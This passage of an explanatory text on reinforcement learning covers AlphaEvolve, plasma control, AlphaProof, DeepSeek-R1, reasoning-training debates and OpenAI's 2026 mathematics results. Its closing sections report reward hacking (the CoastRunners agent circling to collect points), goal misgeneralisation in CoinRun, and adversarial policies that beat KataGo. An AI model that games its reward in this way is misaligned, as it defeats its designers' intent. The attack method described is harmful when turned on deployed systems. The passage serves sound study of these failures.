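1. It selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
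2. A language model proposes a change to one of the programs.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the program is promising, it goes into the database, where it can appear in later prompts.

The database keeps the highest-scoring programs, but also programs of different kinds and separate groups that develop independently, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that later leads to a better one. The published system used two of Google's models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones.

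AlphaEvolve is a search guided by a score. It isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the scores only determine which programs appear in the language model's prompts and don't change the model's weights. When the search ends, the database contains better programs, but the model is no more likely than before to write a good program for the next problem. AlphaTensor's network, by contrast, kept what it learned from one matrix size and used it on others.

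Sutton and Barto exclude evolutionary methods from their definition of reinforcement learning because these methods judge complete candidates and don't learn from the individual decisions along the way. AlphaEvolve also scores whole programs. If a change to one line improves the score, the entire program survives, including any lines that make it worse. Someone could argue that AlphaEvolve's model and database together form a system that improves through reward, but in that broad sense any evolutionary search would count as reinforcement learning.

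The two approaches can also be combined. Novikov and colleagues cite another group's work, which uses reinforcement learning to update the language model during the search, and say more research is needed to find out how much this helps at AlphaEvolve's scale.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a standard numerical program for splitting tensors, rather than choosing the terms itself. The score was the smallest number of terms the program found, together with how often it succeeded from different random starting points. In a sequence of 15 successful changes, AlphaEvolve altered how the program set its initial values, measured its errors and added random noise. The evaluator rounded the results to integers or half-integers to ensure the solutions were exact.

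The resulting programs beat the best known results for 14 matrix sizes. One was a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. It was the first method in 56 years to improve on Strassen's 49 that both works outside arithmetic modulo 2 and can be applied to blocks of larger matrices. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49 multiplications but relied on $ab$ being equal to $ba$, which is true of numbers but usually not of matrices, so they don't work on blocks.

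The first 48-multiplication method had little practical value for matrices of ordinary numbers because it used complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the $4\times4$ Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists a later 48-multiplication method that avoids this problem by using only fractions and whole numbers, and challenges AI systems to find a method with 47. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum, but notes that a solution might come from more computing power alone and give mathematicians no new insight.

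Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One geometrical problem was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere so that they all touch it. AlphaEvolve increased the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

Google also uses programs that AlphaEvolve produced. One is a short formula that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each job, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning system because it performed better and engineers could understand and correct it more easily. Another program made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut their total training time by 1%.

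AlphaEvolve's performance depends on more than its language model. On both matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, it did worse when researchers gave the model the same initial program every time, so that it couldn't build on its successes. It also did worse without information about the problem in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, it did worse with only a small model too.

Follow-up work supports the general method but also shows how much people contribute. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports more mathematical results and cites a separate project that used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best route in the travelling salesman problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic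 Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to a form of encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered missing constraints only after seeing the results, and then had to revise the score to guide the search towards valid solutions. AlphaEvolve therefore automates the search for a good program, but people still do much of the defining of what counts as good.

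### Controlling a plasma

A tokamak is a physical machine, unlike the other problems in this section, which take place inside a computer where a program can calculate the exact result of each action. Its doughnut-shaped vessel is used for nuclear fusion research, and magnetic fields inside it hold a *plasma*, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The controller has to keep adjusting the magnets because the plasma can quickly drift into the wall.

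Conventional tokamak control systems use several controllers, for example for the plasma's position, current and shape. Engineers have to keep these from interfering with one another, and redesign much of the system when researchers want a new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced these controllers with one neural network on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The network read the sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

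The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, since trial and error on the real machine would have been slow and could have damaged it. At every step, a reward function combined the objectives for that experiment into a single number. These could include the plasma's electric current, position, outline and elongation. An episode stopped early, with a penalty, if the policy exceeded an operating limit such as the maximum current in a coil.

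A plasma experiment lasting 0.9 seconds involves about 9,000 decisions, more than most of the games in the earlier sections. But the reward arrives at every step instead of once at the end. If the plasma begins to drift, the reward falls almost immediately, which leaves far fewer earlier decisions that could have caused the drop.

Training used an *actor-critic* method, in which a policy network (the actor) learns from the estimates of a value network (the critic). The actor had to be small enough to run 10,000 times a second. The critic was needed only in training, so it could be much larger and retain information from earlier measurements. AlphaStar's designers had similarly given the value function, but not the policy, information about both players.

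A policy that works in a simulator may fail on the real machine. To reduce this risk, the researchers added realistic delays and sensor noise to the simulation, and they varied properties of the plasma that they couldn't control precisely. They also ended a training episode whenever the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. Otherwise, training could have favoured actions that worked only because of errors in the simulation.

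In each real experiment, a conventional controller first formed the plasma and then handed control to the network. The researchers did not adjust the network's weights after the simulated training. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the plasma's current, in thousands of amperes (kA), and in the position of its edge.

| Experiment | Error in current | Error in shape |
|---|---|---|
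| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall plasma (elongation of 1.9) | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape planned for ITER, a much larger tokamak | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| D-shaped plasma with the D reversed | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads out the exhaust | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

Degrave and colleagues had considered errors of up to 5 kA and 2 cm reasonable for the basic sequence, and all five experiments stayed within those limits. But the method for reconstructing the plasma's edge is accurate only to about 1 cm, so the smallest shape errors are less certain than they look.

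The tall plasma was a demanding test because it was especially unstable. A small vertical drift would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in 0.7 milliseconds, leaving the controller only seven steps to respond. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of a test. For this task, the researchers changed the starting conditions in training and rewarded the network for keeping both plasmas in position while increasing their currents. They did not specify the plasmas' exact shapes.

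These results are strong evidence that a policy trained by reward in simulation can control a difficult physical system, but weaker evidence that it controls the plasma better than conventional methods. Degrave and colleagues accept that existing methods could probably have stabilised the two plasmas, though only after much more design work. Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, also writes that traditional controllers can produce the shapes in these experiments, but that the reinforcement learning approach is more straightforward.

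Researchers have since tried to make the method more practical. The original approach needed a long training run for each new experiment, and its controllers could settle slightly off target. Researchers reduced these steady errors by giving the network the current error and its running total, as conventional controllers do, which narrowed the accuracy gap between the two kinds of controller. They also changed the reward to improve precision, and shortened training by dividing episodes into pieces and starting from policies trained for other tasks.

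In 2024 another team, led by researchers at Princeton, used reward to train a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to avoid *tearing instabilities*, which disturb the magnetic field and can end an experiment. The controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the predicted risk of an instability low.

Faster simulators should also help, because reinforcement learning needs a lot of simulated experience. Google DeepMind released its TORAX plasma simulator in May 2024, according to an updated version of its *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022). In October 2025 the company announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to use TORAX and reinforcement learning to prepare to operate SPARC, a tokamak designed to produce more fusion power than the heating power its plasma absorbs.

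## Mathematics: AlphaProof and language models trained on checkable answers

The plasma controller learned from a simulator that only approximated the real machine. A proof checker is more reliable, because it can establish whether every step of a proof written in a formal language is valid. If a problem has a known numerical answer, an even simpler program can compare the model's answer with it. Researchers call rewards from automatic checks like these *verifiable rewards*. DeepMind used a proof checker to train AlphaProof, a close relative of AlphaZero, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used known answers to train the language model DeepSeek-R1.

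### Proof steps as moves

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. The user states a theorem and then gives commands called *tactics*, each of which changes the known facts or the goals still to prove. For example, to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true, the user can give one tactic that assumes P and Q are true and another that splits the goal into proving Q and proving P. Both goals follow directly from the assumption. When no goals remain, Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the complete proof.

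In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned this process into a game for AlphaProof. The state is the current list of facts and goals, and a move is a tactic, written as text. An episode ends when Lean accepts a proof or the computing budget runs out. As in AlphaTensor's game, every move has a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher.

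When a tactic splits a goal in two, the return from that point is the return for the part that needs more tactics. If the parts need three and seven more tactics, the return is −7 rather than −10. If the same ten tactics were divided evenly, it would be −5. The rule therefore favours proofs that break a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and these outputs guide a tree search like AlphaZero's. A tactic can be almost any text, so the search can't list them all. Instead, it samples a few from the network at each position and draws more at positions it visits often. Because there is no opponent, the search doesn't have to commit to one move at a time, so it keeps extending a single tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

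The search converts the estimated number of remaining tactics, $T$, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$Q = \gamma^{\,T-1}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a goal that needs three more tactics scores 0.81 and one that needs seven scores 0.53. When choosing a tactic, the search favours high scores. When a goal has been split into parts, the search uses $1-Q$ to choose between them. The easier part then gets 0.19 and the harder part 0.47, so the search goes to the harder part first. Both parts need a proof, so time spent on the easy one is wasted if the hard one is impossible.

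### Training on translated problems

Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a system that learns mathematics needs many different problems, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each problem. Of 50 representative Olympiad problems, it translated 60% correctly in a single attempt. The rate was 81% in algebra and 33% in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

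Even a wrong translation was useful. Suppose a problem concerns every positive whole number and the translation leaves out "positive". The new statement may be false, but AlphaProof can practise by disproving it.

Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof did not start from random weights. Its network first learned to predict text in a large collection of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. In the main stage of training, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the translated statements. It gave priority to statements that were new or that it solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches after failures. Failed attempts did not change the network, but when Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to choose that proof's tactics and trained its value estimates to predict the number of remaining steps.

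This procedure avoids part of the credit assignment problem. AlphaProof's search may try thousands of tactics that lead nowhere, but they get no credit because the finished proof leaves them out. REINFORCE, by contrast, credits every move in a won game, including the blunders. An accepted proof can still contain unnecessary steps, and these do get credit.

The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more.

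AlphaProof also trains while solving the hardest problems. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then repeats its usual training on these variants and the original. The easier variants let AlphaProof earn rewards for related skills before it can solve the original problem, which gives no reward until it is solved.

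The table shows the share of problems solved in each of two sets that Hubert and colleagues kept out of training. One contains past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and the other comes from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
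| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier result on the same Putnam problems was 5.3%. The variants' contribution is harder to judge. Hubert and colleagues write that this training often solves problems that more search alone would not. But 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, and the comparison doesn't include a search that used 500 TPU-days. On the IMO problems, raising the search budget 360-fold added 10.5 percentage points, and the next 1,000-fold increase, with the variants, added 14.6. Search alone might have continued to improve at a similar rate.

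### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems, worth seven points each, for the best school students from each country. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. This is consistent with AlphaProof's results on past IMO problems. It solved over 70% of those in algebra and number theory but only 20% in combinatorics.

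The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the competition's rules and gave all four full points.

Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), whereas each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days of training on variants. Experts also translated the problems into Lean by hand, which took more than a day for one of the combinatorics problems. The judges had advised that translation was not the main concern, and in a side experiment the automatic translator handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved. The result therefore probably did not depend on human translation, though it may have depended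 on the extra time.

AlphaProof also had help from Gemini on problems that ask for an unknown, such as all the functions with a certain property. A solver needs the answer to such a problem before it can prove that answer correct, so Gemini proposed 500 candidates for each one. In short searches, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

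AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a program that reasons by fixed rules. It solved the 2024 geometry problem by adding a point that created useful pairs of similar triangles, and it finished 19 seconds after receiving the formal version. Google DeepMind trained the language model on artificially generated examples, and the announcement mentions no training by reward. The seven points AlphaGeometry 2 contributed to the total of 28 are therefore not evidence about reinforcement learning.

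### DeepSeek-R1: comparing answers within a group

AlphaProof needs a formal statement and proof, but a language model can work in ordinary language. If the problem has a known answer, a simple program can check the model's final answer without checking its reasoning. The model's policy gives a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The state is the question and the text generated so far, and a complete response is one episode.

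Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained to predict text from web pages and books. They then trained it by reward, without first showing it worked solutions, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, which a program checked by comparing it with the known answer or, for code, by running a set of tests. The other half was for putting the reasoning in a marked section before the answer. The researchers decided against using a neural network to score the reasoning, because the model could learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

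The method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

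| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training makes the first answer more probable and the others less probable. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The rarer result always has an advantage further from zero. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

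The group average is the baseline. Most earlier systems used a value network for this, but for a large language model that would mean training a second network of about the same size. Guo and colleagues add that the final result is hard to predict from a partly written answer. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as the de facto standard for training on verifiable rewards.

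In the example, every token in the first answer gets the same advantage of 1.73. If the answer includes a false start that the model later corrects, the false start gets as much credit as the decisive step. This is close to the equal sharing that Minsky considered in 1961. As with REINFORCE, the useful steps stand out only over a very large number of answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 training steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The total was about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

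### Scores before and after

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The average score for a single answer rose from 15.6% before training to 77.9% after. When the model answered each question 16 times and the most common answer was used, the score was 86.7%.

The model's responses also became much longer, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although the reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Both the score and the response length jumped late in training, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length to about 65,000 tokens.

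DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers alternated between training on examples and training by reward. The table includes LiveCodeBench, a test of programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (reward only) | 77.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 after a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 57.5% |
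| After the first training by reward | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| After a larger set of examples | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| After the second training by reward | 79.8% | 65.9% |

The first round of training by reward added 15 points on AIME. The final model scored only 1.9 points higher on AIME than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a difference that means little on a test of 30 problems. The later stages did improve the model's programming and made it much better at following instructions.

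The source of the ability is less clear. A few thousand examples were enough to bring the score to 59.0%, which suggests that the base model already had much of what it needed. Guo and colleagues accept this, and write that the base model's training text included much mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In their view, this text let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified and strengthened the good ones.

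### New ability or greater reliability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether such training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

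$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and training has the following effect.

| | Chance of solving problem X | Chance of solving problem Y | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

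One objection is that a model can guess the answer. Someone who picked AIME answers at random would have about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in one set, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The programming results also support their conclusion, since a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

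The training method probably explains this. In some of these experiments, the model gave eight answers to each question during training. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will include a correct answer less than 1% of the time. When all eight are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem, as happened to DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Training on other problems still changes the weights, and may make the model lose its rare correct solution. Using 32 answers per question helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Making the trained model's output more random recovered only part of the loss.

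Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base model sets the limit of what the trained model can do. Part of their evidence is that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. A model can also produce a solution too rarely for it to be useful. AlphaGo Zero's first network, with random weights, could in principle have played every game the finished program won, but training still gave it an ability it lacked in practice. The useful comparison is therefore how many attempts each model needs to solve a problem.

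AlphaProof's results show the opposite on this measure. Its final network solved about 30% of the past IMO problems with 300 search simulations. Hubert and colleagues report that versions from earlier in training could not reach that level even with vastly more search. AlphaProof trained for much longer and on far more problems than the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and its search could find proofs that the network would rarely have produced by itself. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from how people were training language models in 2025. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training on verifiable rewards would overcome it.

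They also found that *distillation* did increase the number of problems a small model could solve. In distillation, the small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, which in their test was DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore learn methods that are new to it by imitating another model that developed them with the help of reward.

Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training by reward raised the pass@1 of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The decline is in the same direction as Yue and colleagues' results, but if the test had 30 problems, it reflects a difference of only one problem, from 20 correct to 19.

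*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding by Shao and colleagues that Alibaba's Qwen-Math models improved even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the models already had. The paper also reports a test of random rewards on open-ended questions, with a second language model supplying the reward. A model trained with a randomly initialised scorer won 55.8% of comparisons with its base model, where 50% would mean no improvement. Models trained with real scorers won more than 59%, and up to 70%, so some of the improvement depended on the content of the reward.

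*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model if the problems come in a suitable order. This is plausible because success on easier problems can make the first correct answer to a harder one more likely. The RNA design agent and Go-Explore's second phase also began with easier versions of their tasks.

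Good evidence shows that many training runs on open models mainly made them more reliable. This is valuable, since a person who asks a question once will rarely see a correct answer that appears only once in 256 attempts. The evidence does not show that training with verifiable rewards cannot add new abilities, and AlphaProof is a strong counterexample.

### Olympiad gold in 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it worked within the students' time limits without internet access or other tools, and three former IMO winners marked the proofs. OpenAI ran the test itself. Google DeepMind has also reached gold-medal level.

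OpenAI's model didn't need AlphaProof's formal translations or its days of extra training. But a proof in ordinary language is much harder to score automatically than a number or a Lean proof. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs for reinforcement learning. OpenAI credited recent advances in reinforcement learning and heavy computation while the model was answering, but it did not explain what had graded the proofs in place of people.

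The need to check proofs soon became clear on research problems. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians contributed ten problems to a test called First Proof, whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trial, models from OpenAI and Google confidently produced proofs of all ten problems, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI later said that at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those.

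### The mathematics OpenAI released in October 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and chosen the results it considered significant. That is about nine families per 100 problems, though a family need not correspond to a single problem.

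The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites *Scientific American* as saying that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The Navier–Stokes work used many agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computation.

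Some of the claims would be major discoveries. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a certain function equals zero. The manuscript claims that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, while the full hypothesis would rule out any above 1/2. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that this result and a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, did not follow the standard procedure. People also edited the Riemann manuscript to make it easier to read.

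Corrections began the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. The small share withdrawn, three of 722, is weak evidence of a low error rate because experts had not had time to study most of the papers.

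About 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The evidence for these is stronger, because Lean should catch a mistake like the sign error. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and Lean can't establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI warned that the results without formal versions could contain errors. The independent advisory group of mathematicians it consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

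The group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computation and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but not the prompts or the model's name. It has published very little about the training. Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof's reward, training data and computing costs, and Guo and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1's reward formula and settings. Outsiders don't know whether the reward for OpenAI's model came from Lean, known answers or another model's judgement, or how many of the 4,000 problems OpenAI's model could have solved before that training.

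## When high reward does not mean the intended ability

Lean accepts only valid proofs, so AlphaProof could not earn its reward without proving or disproving a statement. Few rewards match their purpose so closely. A score may leave out something the designers wanted. Even a correct score can reinforce behavior that accompanied success in training but fails elsewhere. A program that learns by playing itself may never encounter the positions it handles worst. Training results can look excellent despite any of these problems.

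### A boat race without a finish

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around it. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes training an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind rated its Atari agents by comparing their scores with those of humans, and by that measure this agent would count as superhuman.

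This is an example of *reward hacking*, earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The learning itself worked, because circling earned more points than completing the course normally. Better credit assignment might only have led the agent to the lagoon sooner.

Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The kind of shaping that is guaranteed not to do this, which OpenAI Five's designers followed only loosely, gives every state a number $\Phi$ and pays the agent for changes in it:

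$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is how far along the course the boat is, as a percentage, and $\gamma = 1$. Moving from 40% to 50% earns 10 points and drifting back loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing. By contrast, if the three targets are worth 10 points each, a circle through them earns 30 points every time. The agent would still need a main reward for finishing, since a bonus based on $\Phi$ only helps it find the way.

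OpenAI also suggested learning from human demonstrations, because most people would finish the race. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which the reward was correct. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent with PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

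In the training levels, the agent always reached the coin by running right, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. The agent could not learn from the reward which of the two mattered. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralisation*. The boat kept scoring well while doing the wrong thing, but the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on once the coin moves, so testing it on changed levels exposes the fault.

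An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, found that its agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so the difference is weak evidence that it was looking for the coin.

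Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value network. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy kept the agent moving through it in all 114 tests. The two networks had trained together on the same reward but had learned different substitutes for the coin.

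A substitute can also be something that helps the agent earn reward later. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless.

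Varying the coin's position during training helped. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

### How an attacker beat KataGo

Tony Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a weak player that reliably beat KataGo, the open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method. Neither of the earlier explanations applies here, because the reward in Go is winning, which is exactly what the designers want, and a program that plays to win in training should also play to win in a match.

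The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so training did not push it to copy KataGo's style. In ordinary self-play, the search assumes the opponent will play as the program itself would. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

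An attacker with random weights would almost always lose to the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained the attacker against early versions. Once it won often enough, they moved on to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of what KataGo's training took. A simple rule limiting when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program.

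The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
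| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched program. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, a cycle like those in StarCraft II. Researchers had argued that such cycles should become rare among very strong Go players, which would make self-play reliable at this level.

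Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players used the same idea against several other Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not a quirk of one network and a shared cause is more likely.

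### The defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 simulations per move.

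Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One consisted of nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's network design, which builds up a representation of the board from local patterns, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program from scratch by self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move.

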